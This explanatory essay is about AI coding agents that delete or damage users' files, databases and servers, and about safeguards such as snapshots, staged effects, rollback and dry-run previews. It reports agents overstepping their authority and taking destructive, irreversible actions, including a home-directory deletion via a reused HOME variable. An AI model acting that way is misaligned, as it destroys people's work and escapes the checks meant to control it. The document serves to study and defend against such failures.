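A harder test in the April card required the model to undo its own changes at the end of a long session and leave a simulated user's work alone. GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 0.08 on preserving the user's work, compared with 0.88 on the main test. GPT-5.5 reached 0.57 after OpenAI trained it on this kind of task, and it scored 0.52 on undoing its own work perfectly. A request like "undo everything you did" therefore remains risky when a person has been editing the same files.

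OpenAI reports that its later model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive and other misaligned actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests. A separate test gave models difficult or impossible tasks that could lead them to exceed their authority. Sol, without the finished product's safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while OpenAI recorded no such case for Astra. Neither result can be added to the table, because the tests measure different things.

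Training a model to avoid destructive operations helps even where nobody has restricted them. But training doesn't let anyone turn those operations off, so a model that preserves the user's edits nine times in ten still has the access to delete them the tenth time.

### The home-directory deletions of July 2026

Within days of GPT-5.6's release, the investor Matt Shumer wrote that Sol had accidentally deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Slashdot reports that the software engineer Bruno Lemos lost an entire production database to the same model a few days later. Lemos was using Full Access mode, according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*.

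Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, explained the cause in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July. OpenAI had looked into "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions. Most involved Full Access mode with neither the sandbox nor the automated reviewer running. The model had tried to point `HOME`, an environment variable that holds the path of the user's home directory, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

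A test may need a clean home directory so that the user's own settings don't affect the result, and pointing `HOME` at an empty folder is a common trick. One way for it to go wrong is this:

1. The agent runs `HOME=/tmp/test-home npm test`. In this form, the new value applies only to that one command.
2. The tests finish, and `HOME` again means `/Users/anna`.
3. The agent cleans up with `rm -rf "$HOME"`, which the shell expands to `rm -rf "/Users/anna"`.

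The last command would have been correct if `$HOME` had kept its new value. Anna could not have known which folder would be deleted from an approval prompt that showed only `rm -rf "$HOME"`.

Codex's `workspace-write` sandbox would have confined the damage to temporary files and the project folder, which usually sits inside the home directory. Committed work in the project folder would have survived because the sandbox keeps `.git` read-only.

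Sottiaux's explanation fits Shumer's loss better than Lemos's, because companies rarely keep a production database in someone's home directory. A tendency that OpenAI had already described in the system card may better explain Lemos's loss. OpenAI wrote that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, partly because it tended to treat an action as allowed unless someone had clearly forbidden it. OpenAI also warned that prompts urging the model to persist made this worse, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* connected that warning with the deletions.

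OpenAI accepted that the deletions shouldn't happen even when a user has chosen to run without protection. As Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports, Sottiaux promised new instructions for the model, more steering of users toward safer permission settings, further safeguards and a full post-mortem. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* summarises what he later announced:

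- Codex now instructs the model not to reuse system variables such as `HOME` for temporary folders.
- Automated checks look harder at high-risk deletion commands.
- Reinforcement learning includes further training against destructive behaviour.

Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) adds that Codex now verifies the target of any deletion command before running it. Of these measures, only the checks can stop a deletion the model has already requested. If they expand `$HOME` before the command runs, they address this mistake directly, but they could still miss a deletion inside a script. The new instruction restores some of the cautionary prompting that OpenAI had dropped for this model.

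Other models have made similar mistakes. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, from Tom's Hardware, attributes the deletion to a collision between variables. After OpenAI's fixes, Codex user lasertiger reported on GitHub, in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, that the newer GPT-6 Sol had been told only to reboot a server but wrecked its containers and systemd, the program that starts a Linux machine's services. The user put the cost at more than $10,000. Nobody else has confirmed the report.

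## Snapshots, staged effects and undo

Snapshots keep the old files, so they can be restored if a harmful deletion gets past every check. With staging, the agent works on a copy, so nothing is lost if the deletion hasn't yet reached the real files. The agent's outgoing messages and requests also wait for approval.

### Copy-on-write snapshots

Copying a whole disk before every command would take far too long. Copy-on-write filesystems such as ZFS and Btrfs avoid it. They store a file as a list of blocks, and they don't overwrite a block that a snapshot still uses. Suppose the file `prices.csv` consists of blocks 1, 2 and 3:

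1. The snapshot saves the list "1, 2, 3" without copying any data.
2. The agent changes a price in block 2. The filesystem writes the new contents to an empty block, number 4.
3. The live file is now "1, 4, 3", while the snapshot is still "1, 2, 3".
4. To undo the change, the filesystem makes "1, 2, 3" the live list again.

According to Oracle's *Overview of ZFS Snapshots*, a snapshot takes almost no time to create and uses no extra space at first. It starts to use space as the live files change, because it keeps the old blocks. An agent told to free up space might delete 50 GB of files, find the disk as full as before, and then delete the snapshots.

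The Btrfs manual warns that "a snapshot is not a backup". A snapshot shares blocks with the live files, so a disk fault can damage both. The agent also must not have permission to delete the snapshots. When the agent at PocketOS deleted a volume, the backups visible to the customer disappeared with it.

### Overlay filesystems

An overlay filesystem leaves the original folder alone and puts a second, initially empty one on top. Brown's *Overlay Filesystem*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, calls the original the lower layer and the new folder the upper layer. Programs work in a merged view of the two, and all changes go to the upper layer. Suppose the lower layer is Anna's project folder:

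| What the agent does | Upper layer | Anna's folder |
|---|---|---|
| Reads `customers.py` | Nothing | Unchanged |
| Edits `orders.py` | A full copy with the edit | The old version |
| Creates `letters.py` | The new file | No such file |
| Deletes `notes.txt` | A marker (a "whiteout") that hides the file from the merged view | The file is still there |

To discard the work, Anna deletes the upper layer. To keep it, she copies the changed files into her folder and deletes the files that have markers.

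Linux's built-in overlay filesystem has no command for this last step, and mounting it requires administrator rights. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, describe BranchFS, which adds the step and works without those rights. They designed it for trying several solutions at once. For example, three agents might each attempt the same bug fix in a separate branch. When the first one's tests pass, BranchFS copies its changes into the original folder and invalidates the other two branches, because the files they started from have changed. BranchFS never merges, so it avoids the clean merge that breaks the program, but it also can't combine two agents' work on different tasks. Worktrees remain better for that.

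Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000, and applying 1 MB of changes took 2.1 milliseconds. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) similarly argues against worktrees, because they duplicate every file, even those the agent won't change, and suit text better than large binary files. Its system builds on gVisor, whose Sentry already handles every file operation, and copies a file only when a branch first writes to it.

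An overlay captures whatever shell commands write inside the folder, including ignored files such as `.env`, but not what they write outside it. In BranchFS, for example, a symbolic link with an absolute path outside the branch still leads to the real file.

BranchFS and Linux's overlay both copy a whole file the first time a program changes any part of it. The delay is negligible for source code but can be long for a database, which may keep millions of rows in one file. The shop's database also runs on another machine, so a snapshot of the agent's local files would not include it.

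### Database branches

A database branch uses copy-on-write inside the database. On Neon, a PostgreSQL hosting service, a new branch points to its parent's state and stores only the pages (small fixed-size pieces of data) that it changes. Neon's *Which Postgres platforms support branching a database like Git?* states that creating a branch takes seconds, however large the database is.

Each branch has its own connection address. In the renaming task, Anna can branch the production database and give the agent only the branch's address and password. The agent can then run the migration on realistic data and, if it goes wrong, start again from a fresh branch. Neon can't merge a branch back into its parent, but the migration doesn't need a merge. Once the script is approved, it can run on production, which by then has orders that the branch lacks.

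Neon's *Branching* explains that the branch contains all of the parent's data by default. The agent can therefore read every customer's address, and if the shop's tests send order confirmations, they may send them to real people. Neon can also create a branch with the tables but without their contents, which avoids both problems but makes the tests less realistic.

Branching is slower when an agent explores hundreds of alternatives. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on five kinds of agent work, from software development to a simulation with 1,000 branches. No system finished all five within the two-hour limit. Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt, a database modelled on Git, to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. But as branches and changes accumulated, reads in Dolt became 5 to 4,000 times slower, while Neon's stayed fast. A developer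 who tests one migration at a time will hardly notice either delay.

A branch can also start from a past state of the database. If an agent deletes the wrong rows on Tuesday, Anna can create a branch from Monday's state and copy the rows back. As of July 2025, Neon kept one day of history by default, with a maximum of six hours on the free plan and 30 days on the enterprise plan. The history has to go back further than the time it takes someone to notice the loss.

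Restoring the whole database to Monday would be quicker, but it would erase Tuesday's orders. *EvoUndo* (2026) measured this problem with agents that modify their own harness. The task was to undo one change and keep a later, legitimate one. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 trials because it also erased the later change. Snapshots limited to what the first change had touched worked better, provided the system knew exactly what the change had touched.

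### Restoring the old state when a command fails

Snapshots only help if someone decides when to restore them. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, automates the decision with a rule borrowed from database transactions:

- S(t+1) = S(t) + Δ(C), if command C succeeds
- S(t+1) = S(t), if command C fails

S(t) is the state of the files before the command runs, and Δ(C) stands for the changes it makes. If the command succeeds, the new state is S(t) with those changes applied, and if it fails, the state remains S(t).

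The sandbox sorts each command by a list of rules. It runs read-only commands such as `git status` directly and refuses known destructive ones such as `rm -rf /`. For anything in between, such as `pip install`, it copies the project folder, runs the command and checks the exit code, a number that shows whether the command succeeded. If the code is zero, meaning success, the sandbox discards the copy; otherwise it restores the folder from the copy.

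Yan tested this with a 250 MB Python project and ten scenarios, half of them ordinary and half with errors or destructive commands. With 20 attempts in each category, the sandbox ran all the read-only commands, blocked all the forbidden ones, reversed all the failures and kept all the valid changes.

With the prototype, a `pip install` took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but the extra 1.82 seconds is 39% of 4.69. The prototype spent nearly all of that extra time making a full copy of the folder. If copying time grows in proportion to folder size, a 10 GB project would add over a minute to every such command. A real copy-on-write snapshot would remove most of that delay.

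The rule has a more serious problem, which is that an exit code only reports whether the program did what the command asked:

| Command | Exit code | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| `pip install` breaks off halfway | Not zero | The half-finished installation disappears, as it should |
| `npm test` finds a bug and saves a report | Not zero | The report disappears too |
| `rm -r data`, when the user meant `data-old` | Zero | The sandbox discards its copy, and the data are gone for good |

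Deleting the wrong files counts as a success in this sense, and so does running `rm -rf "$HOME"` with the wrong value of `HOME`, unless the list of forbidden commands includes it. The perfect score for reversing failures doesn't apply to these cases, because the exit code revealed every failure in the test.

### Putting off the decision

One remedy is to keep the old version after a command has succeeded. This is awkward with an ordinary overlay, because other programs can't use the agent's changes until someone applies them to the real folder, and applying them normally removes the ability to undo them. Layers also pile up when many commands are left undecided, and the system has to search through all the layers to find a file.

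Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) propose reversing the overlay in *NaSh*, their design for a command shell that takes instructions in ordinary language. Changes go straight to the real folder, and a side layer stores the old version of each changed file. Everyone can use the new files immediately, and the user can still restore the old versions days later. These take up disk space, so the system might discard the oldest ones when the disk fills up.

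The user could undo one command without undoing later ones, but this can cause conflicts. If the agent edits `orders.py` and Anna then edits it too, undoing the agent's command would erase her work. NaSh would compare version numbers and warn her. Dependencies between commands that change different files would be harder for NaSh to handle. For example, if one command installs a package and a later one installs a second package that depends on it, undoing only the first command would break the second package.

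Gyawali and colleagues present a design but no measurements. The design's main weakness, which follows from its main strength, is that a bad change takes effect at once. If the agent breaks a settings file that the shop's web server reads, the server fails before anyone thinks to undo the edit.

### Cordon: checking a whole task before release

Neither kind of overlay can hold an old version of somebody else's inbox, so outgoing messages need a different treatment. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system of that name, from June 2026, that holds them back until it has checked everything the agent did in the task. Cordon sits between the agent and its tools and keeps three things:

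- **Shadow state:** a separate view of the workspace where the agent's writes and deletions take place. The agent can see them, but nobody else can.
- **Effect outbox:** a list of outward actions, such as messages and service requests, that are ready to go but haven't gone.
- **Lineage graph:** a record of which results came from which earlier ones.

A task goes through three phases. In the *prepare* phase, the agent works as usual while Cordon fills these stores. In the *validate* phase, Cordon checks the files together with the waiting actions and the links between them. It then either *commits*, applying the file changes and sending the approved actions, or *aborts*, discarding the changes and sending nothing.

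The paper states the condition for committing a task T as:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

W and D are the task's local writes and deletions, and E is its set of external effects. Cₜ is the set of constraints at time *t*, which combines what the user wants, what the agent has authority to do, and the organisation's policy. Cordon may commit a task only if the task satisfies those constraints, none of its external effects has gone out, and every write and deletion is still reversible. If Anna withdraws a permission while the agent is working, Cordon applies the new constraints when it decides whether to commit.

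Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that investigates an outage. The application's log contains an API key (a password for programs), and the agent is about to report to coworkers on the chat service Slack.

| Step | What Cordon records | What colleagues can see |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the log | A result, *log*, which contains a secret | Nothing |
| It summarises the log | A result, *summary*, with a link from *log* | Nothing |
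| It writes a note on how to fix the fault | A new file in the shadow state | Nothing |
| It sends a message to Slack | An entry in the outbox, with a link from *summary* | Nothing |
| Cordon validates the task | The path *log → summary → Slack message* | The message, if the agent may send such material there |

Each step is reasonable by itself, since people have to read logs to find faults and normally tell colleagues about an outage. A filter that searches outgoing text for the key would miss it if the summary contained the key in another form, such as split in two or encoded. Cordon relies on the path instead. If the agent lacks authority to send secret-derived material to that channel, Cordon can block the message or ask a person to approve only that message.

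It is hard to tell which inputs a model's sentence came from. A summary can depend on a log without quoting it, so a cautious system has to treat the summary as dependent on the log. If the log contains a secret, even "the outage began at 14:02" counts as derived from that secret and may have to wait for approval, although it reveals nothing secret.

### How Cordon performed

Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each lead to a violation. They took nine categories of existing defence, including prompt-level guards, sandboxes and output filters, and combined each with five kinds of risk:

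- writing to a sensitive file;
- doing so through a command that looks routine;
- sending out a secret from the session;
- running a command that sends out something derived from a secret;
- deleting a large number of files.

An unprotected agent released the violation in all 45 cases. Cordon stopped all 45, while the existing defences stopped 14, missed 26, and detected 5 only after the harm was done.

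The design of the comparison favours Cordon. Cordon's designers chose the five risks, and its rules check for exactly those. The "existing defences" were adapters that imitated the point at which each kind of defence makes its decision, not the actual products. Each adapter was tested only on the five workflows in its own category, so 14 out of 45 is the adapters' combined score, and a company that uses several defences together might stop more.

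The deletion cases show how Cordon handles a command that runs without error but does the wrong thing. In one, a cleanup command stayed inside the permitted workspace, so a sandbox would have let it run. In the shadow state, the command made more deletions than the policy allowed, and Cordon discarded them all. A limit on the number of deletions would not have caught the deletion of one irreplaceable file.

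With every request approved, the average workflow took 31.35 seconds instead of 25.55. About 12 seconds of that was spent waiting for approval, and a real person may take much longer to answer. With risky requests rejected, the average fell to 23.64 seconds because Cordon ended many tasks early, so the drop doesn't mean that honest work got faster. On ordinary tasks from two standard benchmarks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it, scoring 90.0% with it and 87.5% without it on one benchmark, and 100% both times on the other. Neither benchmark focuses on handling secrets, so these results are little help in estimating how often Cordon would hold up a harmless message.

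In 15 trials of a failed step, Cordon restored the local files in about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue every time. `git restore` and `git reset` typically left 73 differences behind, mainly because they ignore files that Git doesn't track, and the agent could never continue. With `git clean` added, the agent could continue in 12 of the 15 trials. The other three failures involved changed file permissions, which Git mostly doesn't record.

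The prototype copies the workspace when each command starts, which takes time, so it leaves out large or busy folders such as `.git` and `node_modules`. It covers only tools whose effects it can observe. If a plugin changes a database through its own connection, Cordon has to refuse the call or record that it couldn't control the effect.

### Reversing an action that has already happened

Holding an action back doesn't work if the agent needs its result. For example, an agent can't install software on a new cloud server while the request to create that server waits in an outbox. The alternative is to let the action happen and, if necessary, reverse it with a compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces this idea to database research on "sagas", which break a long transaction into short ones and pair each with an operation that undoes it.

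Compensating actions differ in how much they repair:

| Action | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a column | Rename it back | Errors in other programs in the meantime |
| Delete rows | Insert them again from a saved copy | Reports drawn up without them |
| Start a cloud server | Shut it down | The bill for the hours it ran |
| Charge a customer | Refund the money | Possibly a fee, and a phone call |
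| Send an email | None, though a correction may help | The recipient has read it |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends sorting actions in advance by whether the system can reverse them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for those it cannot reverse. Someone also has to work out the compensating actions, which are the calls meant to undo the damage. Leaving this to the model is convenient, but *Robust Agent Compensation* points out that the model may make things up, such as the inputs for those calls.

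Few systems offer snapshots, staged effects or undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found any kind of rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Planarian: returning files and services to the same moment

Restoring an agent's files without restoring the services it used can leave the two inconsistent. Suppose an agent corrects some customer records and writes a report on the corrections. If someone then restores only the files, the report disappears but the corrected records stay. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from September 2026 that treats the files and services as one saved version, called a statepoint. The system has three operations.

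Planarian takes a snapshot between two tool calls by freezing the agent's container and saving its files and the memory of its running programs. It saves the files with a ZFS snapshot, and it normally saves only the memory that has changed since the previous snapshot. It also records how many requests the agent has sent to outside services. Those services don't need a snapshot feature of their own.

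To roll back to a statepoint, Planarian stops the container, reverses every outside request made since then, and restores the files and programs. It undoes the newest requests first because later ones may depend on earlier ones. For example, if the agent added a customer and then an order for that customer, Planarian has to delete the order before the customer.

Planarian creates a fork by starting a second container from a saved version, so the agent can try another approach without disturbing the first. The fork covers outside services only if they support branches, as Neon and Dolt do. Otherwise Planarian cuts the new container off from the service, because two containers changing the same database would spoil each other's undo records.

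All requests to outside services pass through a proxy, which prepares for their reversal. Suppose the agent means to correct one customer's city but leaves out the condition that selects the customer, and sends `UPDATE customers SET city = 'Leeds'`. The proxy does three things in a single database transaction:

1. It saves a copy of the rows that the command is about to change.
2. It runs the command, which moves every customer to Leeds.
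3. It records which rows the command affected.

A rollback then restores the old values. The proxy blocks any request that it can't make reversible. So far the prototype handles only database commands, and Guo and colleagues describe the method for rows that an agent adds, changes or deletes. Every other kind of service would need its own rules for reversal.

After a rollback, Planarian keeps the conversation and adds a note recording the rollback and what went wrong on the earlier attempt, so that the agent can try something else. Without such a record, a restored agent may repeat an outside action it has already carried out, as happened in all ten trials in *ACRFence* (2026).

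### What Planarian costs and gains

Guo and colleagues recorded agents at work and replayed the sessions with and without snapshots. The table shows how much time snapshots added per task.

| Tasks | Planarian | Full copies of the container |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 build and configuration tasks | Under 3% | 59% |
| 50 database tasks | 3% | – |

Planarian's overhead is low partly because it takes snapshots while the agent waits for the model's next answer. A faster model would leave less time to take them without delaying the agent. The replays measured how quickly the system can undo a change, but not whether a user would notice a mistake in time or choose the right statepoint.

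In another test, an agent played three computer games and could return to an earlier saved state after losing. With this ability, it scored 15 times as high in Mario and 1.4 times as high in both Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Taking snapshots without using them also raised the scores, perhaps because it changed the games' timing, so some of the gain didn't come from going back. The rest shows that an agent can do better when it can undo its mistakes.

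Planarian's guarantee depends on nobody else changing the data that the agent uses. This is easy to arrange in a test database, but in the shop's production database, a customer might correct her postcode five minutes after the agent wrongly changes her city to Leeds. If Planarian then undoes the agent's change by writing back the whole saved row, it restores the right city but also replaces the corrected postcode with the old one.

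### Effects that no rollback reaches

Cordon can stop a message only before it is sent. Planarian's proxy would have to refuse the message, because nothing can reverse it. Yan makes the same point about web requests, which no filesystem snapshot can "un-send". If an API key leaks, the company can cancel it and issue a new one, but it can't do that for a customer's home address.

Reading can be irreversible too. Planarian leaves the conversation intact when it rolls back, so an agent that has read the customer table still has the customers' names in its context, and the company that runs the model has already received them.

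Gyawali and colleagues suggest that services should offer an undo operation with each action and state its limits. A bank might allow a transfer to be cancelled for an hour, and a cloud provider might undo a server order by deleting the server without refunding the payment. If one action sets off several others, the earliest undo deadline applies to all of them. Until services work this way, it helps to put the irreversible step last. If an agent emails customers about a new feature before running the migration and the migration fails, a rollback restores the database, but the customers still expect the feature.

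## Dry runs: previews computed by the tool

A mistake in an irreversible action has to be caught before the action runs. In a dry run, the tool that would make the change works out what it would do, such as which files it would delete, and prints that instead of doing it.

Some tools only read files or settings to compute a preview. Others run nearly the whole operation, and a database can make the change and then roll it back. So a preview can have side effects, and what it leaves out depends on the method.

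### Listing the targets

`git clean -n` scans the working directory as the real command would, but prints lines such as `Would remove notes.txt` instead of deleting anything.

The preview is accurate only if the real command uses the same options. An agent that runs `git clean -n` and then `git clean -fdx` deletes more than it previewed, because `-d` and `-x` widen the deletion. Even when the preview includes `-d`, Git usually prints a single line for a whole untracked directory, so `Would remove data/` doesn't show how many files the directory contains.

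The copying tool rsync makes one folder match another and, with `--delete`, removes files that the source no longer has. Its manual describes `--dry-run` as a trial run with "mostly the same output as a real run". Without an option such as `-v`, both runs normally print nothing, and an agent could wrongly conclude that there is nothing to change.

By default, rsync looks for files whose size or modification time has changed, according to the Arch Linux manual page. If a file's contents differ but its size and time don't, both the preview and the real run skip it. The preview is therefore correct about what rsync will do, but an empty list doesn't prove that the folders are identical. The dry run also writes nothing to the destination, so it can't show whether the disk there is too full.

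### Comparing the configuration with what exists

Terraform's preview compares the cloud resources that a configuration file asks for with those that exist. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* gives three steps:

1. Terraform reads the current state of the resources it manages and updates its own record of them.
2. It compares the configuration with that record.
3. It lists the actions that would make the resources match the configuration.

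Terraform sends only read requests to the cloud provider while planning, so an agent with a read-only cloud account can usually produce a plan but cannot apply it. But a configuration can make Terraform run an external program during planning, so even a preview of an untrusted configuration should run in a sandbox.

In the earlier example, an agent tidied the shop's configuration by renaming the block `shop_db` to `customer_db`. The Terraform plan would end with "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy", which should alarm anyone who expected only the name to change. But Terraform manages the database server, not its contents, so the summary would be the same for an empty test database.

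The option `-refresh=false` makes planning faster by skipping the first step. Terraform then ignores changes people made outside it, and HashiCorp warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or wrong.

A harness can have Terraform return an exit code that shows whether the plan contains any changes. The code is 2 whether the plan adds a label or deletes a database, so the harness has to read the list of actions to stop deletions.

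### Running everything except the change

Kubernetes runs containers across a group of machines, following stored descriptions of what should be running. Its command-line program, `kubectl`, offers two kinds of dry run. The first, `--dry-run=client`, prints the description it would send without submitting it to the server. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that this wasn't enough because the server fills in missing values, may alter others, and performs checks that the client can't.

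With `--dry-run=server`, the server checks permissions, fills in default values, merges the change and validates the result. It then returns what it would have saved, without saving it. This catches far more mistakes, but Kubernetes starts containers only after saving a description, so the dry run can approve a new version of the shop even if the container image doesn't exist.

Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real request, so an agent that can preview a deletion can also delete. A company that wants to allow only previews needs a program between the agent and the Kubernetes server that holds the credential and marks every request as a dry run. That program has to send `dryRun=All`, because the server carries out the change if `dryRun` has no value.

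In PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, a command with the `-WhatIf` flag runs normally until it is about to change something. It then calls the `ShouldProcess` function, which prints a description of the change and tells the command to skip it. Marquette, in *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess*, advises placing this call right next to the change, so that the preparation and checks still run and the user can see any errors. If the command's author forgets to put a change behind this call, the command makes that change even with `-WhatIf`.

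Ansible sets up servers by working through a list of tasks called a playbook. Each task uses a module, a small program for one kind of job, such as copying a file. In check mode, modules that support it report what they would change. According to Ansible's *Validating tasks*, the others "report nothing and do nothing", so a missing line can mean that nothing would change or that the module doesn't support check mode. The cloud company IONOS supports check mode only in its modules for user accounts. IONOS's *check mode and diff* warns that even with these modules, the real request can fail after the check passes.

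### Making the change and rolling it back

An agent can preview a database change by running it inside a transaction, a group of commands that takes effect as a whole or not at all. The agent sends `BEGIN`, runs the migration, checks the result and sends `ROLLBACK`. Before rolling back, it can query a renamed column and get an exact count of affected rows. No other user sees the change.

But the database does real work, and some effects reach other people or outlast the rollback:

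- **Locks.** While the rename is open, PostgreSQL makes every other query on the table wait, including reads. If the agent waits 30 seconds for the model's next answer before rolling back, the shop can't look up a customer for 30 seconds.
- **Counters.** PostgreSQL issues order numbers from a counter called a sequence. PostgreSQL doesn't take numbers back after a rollback, so a rehearsal can leave gaps. If the migration resets the counter to 1, the counter stays reset, and new orders may fail because their numbers are already in use.
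- **Outside effects.** If the change sets off a database function that calls a web service, the rollback doesn't cancel the call.
- **Late checks.** A database can postpone some of its rules until the commit. A rehearsal that never commits can succeed where the real migration would fail.

In MySQL, another widely used database system, most changes to a table's structure commit immediately, so an agent that runs `DROP TABLE` as a rehearsal actually drops the table.

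The rehearsal also needs an account that can make the change, and it differs from the real change only in its final command. Running it on a database branch instead avoids the locks and counter problems on the live system, and the agent doesn't need access to production.

### Why a preview can be wrong

Some values don't exist until the change runs. Terraform prints `(known after apply)` in their place. phoenixNAP's *terraform plan Command* gives IP addresses and generated IDs as examples. If a firewall rule admits whatever address a new server receives, a reviewer can't check that address in advance. In Ansible's check mode, a task that depends on an earlier task's result produces no output. If a playbook looks for an old version of the shop and deletes any it finds, the preview may therefore not show the deletion.

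The tool may also not account for everything the change triggers. Kubernetes groups resources into namespaces, and deleting a namespace deletes everything in it. A dry run lists only the namespace, because other parts of Kubernetes remove the contents later. Similarly, a database may delete a customer's saved addresses along with the customer, but the count of deleted customers doesn't include the addresses.

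Companies can add their own checks, called webhooks, to Kubernetes, and these may change other systems when they run. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the server rejects a dry run unless every relevant webhook has declared that it will cause no side effects. The server can't verify the declaration, so a dry run can still cause a real change if a webhook's author was careless.

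Sometimes part of the code ignores the flag. When a PowerShell function in one script module calls a function in another, the second doesn't inherit `-WhatIf`, so two modules that each preview correctly can make real changes when combined. Marquette considers this flaw very dangerous. In an Ansible playbook, a task marked `check_mode: false` makes its changes even during a check. Ansible's `--diff` option also makes the changes it reports unless it is combined with `--check`.

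Agents add another risk because they write so many scripts. Suppose an agent writes `cleanup.sh` and a later session runs `./cleanup.sh --dry-run`. A shell script ignores arguments it never reads, so if the first agent didn't implement the flag, the script deletes the files. Searching the script for the flag before running it can prevent this.

A preview can also be correct when the tool computes it and wrong by the time the command runs.

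### How 312 rows become 8,708

Suppose Anna asks the agent to remove old accounts that have never placed an order. The agent counts the rows that match this condition:

`last_order IS NULL AND created_at < '2024-01-01'`

It finds 312, which sounds right, and asks Anna to approve a deletion with the same condition. She is in a meeting.

| Time | Event | Matching rows |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent runs the preview | 312 |
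| 14:10 | Four of those customers place their first order | 308 |
| 14:15 | A colleague imports 8,400 customers from a shop the company has bought; all signed up before 2024, and their orders will follow in a second import | 8,708 |
| 14:20 | Anna approves, and the agent runs the deletion | 8,708 |

The preview was accurate, Anna read it, and the agent ran exactly the command she had approved, but the shop still lost 8,400 real customers. She had approved a condition, and by 14:20 it matched different people than it had in the preview.

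Programmers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem. Sensible rules for agents can fail to prevent it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) labels tools by their effects and calls a session "effect-safe" if the user confirmed a proposal before each destructive call, the agent did not repeat a write that would take effect twice, and the agent read the relevant data before changing them. Anna's agent met all three requirements, because the definition doesn't limit how long before the change the agent may have read the data.

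### Three ways to tie the action to the preview

An agent that uses Terraform should save its plan. `terraform plan -out=tfplan` writes the proposed actions to a file, and `terraform apply tfplan` then performs only those actions, according to HashiCorp. Without a file, `terraform apply` computes a new plan. If a reviewer approves the output of `terraform plan` and the agent then runs `terraform apply -auto-approve`, Terraform carries out a plan that nobody has reviewed.

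Terraform also rejects a saved plan that is out of date. A reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains how Terraform detects this. Terraform's record has a serial number that goes up whenever Terraform saves a new version. The plan file contains the serial number of the record it was based on, and Terraform rejects the file if the latest record has a different number. This check misses changes that someone makes by hand in the cloud provider's console, because they don't update the record.

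HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* states that Terraform runs a saved plan, including any deletions, without asking for confirmation, because it treats passing the plan file as approval. The plan therefore has to be approved before the command runs, and the agent must not be able to replace the file after approval. The file can also contain passwords in plain text, so it shouldn't go into a pull request.

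**Saving the list of rows.** In the deletion example, the agent can save the identifiers of the 312 customers and ask Anna to approve that list. The imported customers aren't on it, so they won't be deleted. But the list still includes the four people who ordered at 14:10. The deletion should therefore remove only rows that are on the list and still meet the original condition.

**Check the count inside the transaction.** A program outside the agent's control can compare the number of deleted rows with the approved number before making the deletion final:

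1. Begin a transaction.
2. Run the deletion and record the number of rows that the database reports.
3. If the number is 312, commit. Otherwise, roll back and show the user both numbers.

Here is what each version would have done at 14:20:

| Safeguard | Rows deleted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,708 | The shop loses 8,400 imported customers |
| Count must be 312 | 0 | Anna has to look again |
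| Fixed list | 312 | The shop loses four customers who have just ordered |
| Fixed list and original condition | 308 | Only the intended accounts go |

The count check is the easiest to add to an existing system, but it doesn't verify which rows make up the total. If four customers had dropped out and four others had taken their place, the count would still have been 312. The agent must not control the expected number, or it could respond to the error by changing 312 to 8,708.

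A system can also attach a version number to each record and refuse a write based on an old version. If a Kubernetes update includes the version it was based on and the object has changed since, the server returns a conflict error. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that this also blocks some safe actions. In their example, an agent has read that a data snapshot passed validation and is about to promote it for wider use. A version check stops the agent after either a routine audit note or a failed validation, because both raise the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe.

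The alternative is a predicate check, which tests whether the condition that matters still holds, as in the last row of the table for Anna's customers. The agent can continue after a harmless change such as an added audit note, but whoever writes the check has to think of every condition that matters. If Anna's check covered only the sign-up date, it would miss the new orders. To compare the two approaches, Zheng and colleagues replay the same proposed actions after harmless and harmful changes and examine the lasting effects.

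### A test that erased a home directory

Each of these methods assumes that the tool's preview mode is safe. If an agent tests a deletion tool on real files, their safety depends on code that nobody has yet shown to work.

That happened to the developer Sebastien Guillemot in August 2026. The agents on his machine kept filling the temporary folder, `/tmp`, with gigabytes of leftover files. In *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) writes that he asked Claude Fable to give each agent its own part of `/tmp` that would empty itself afterwards. Fable warned that an agent left open for a week could lose files it still needed, and wrote a script to detect active agents. Guillemot told it the script felt too complicated.

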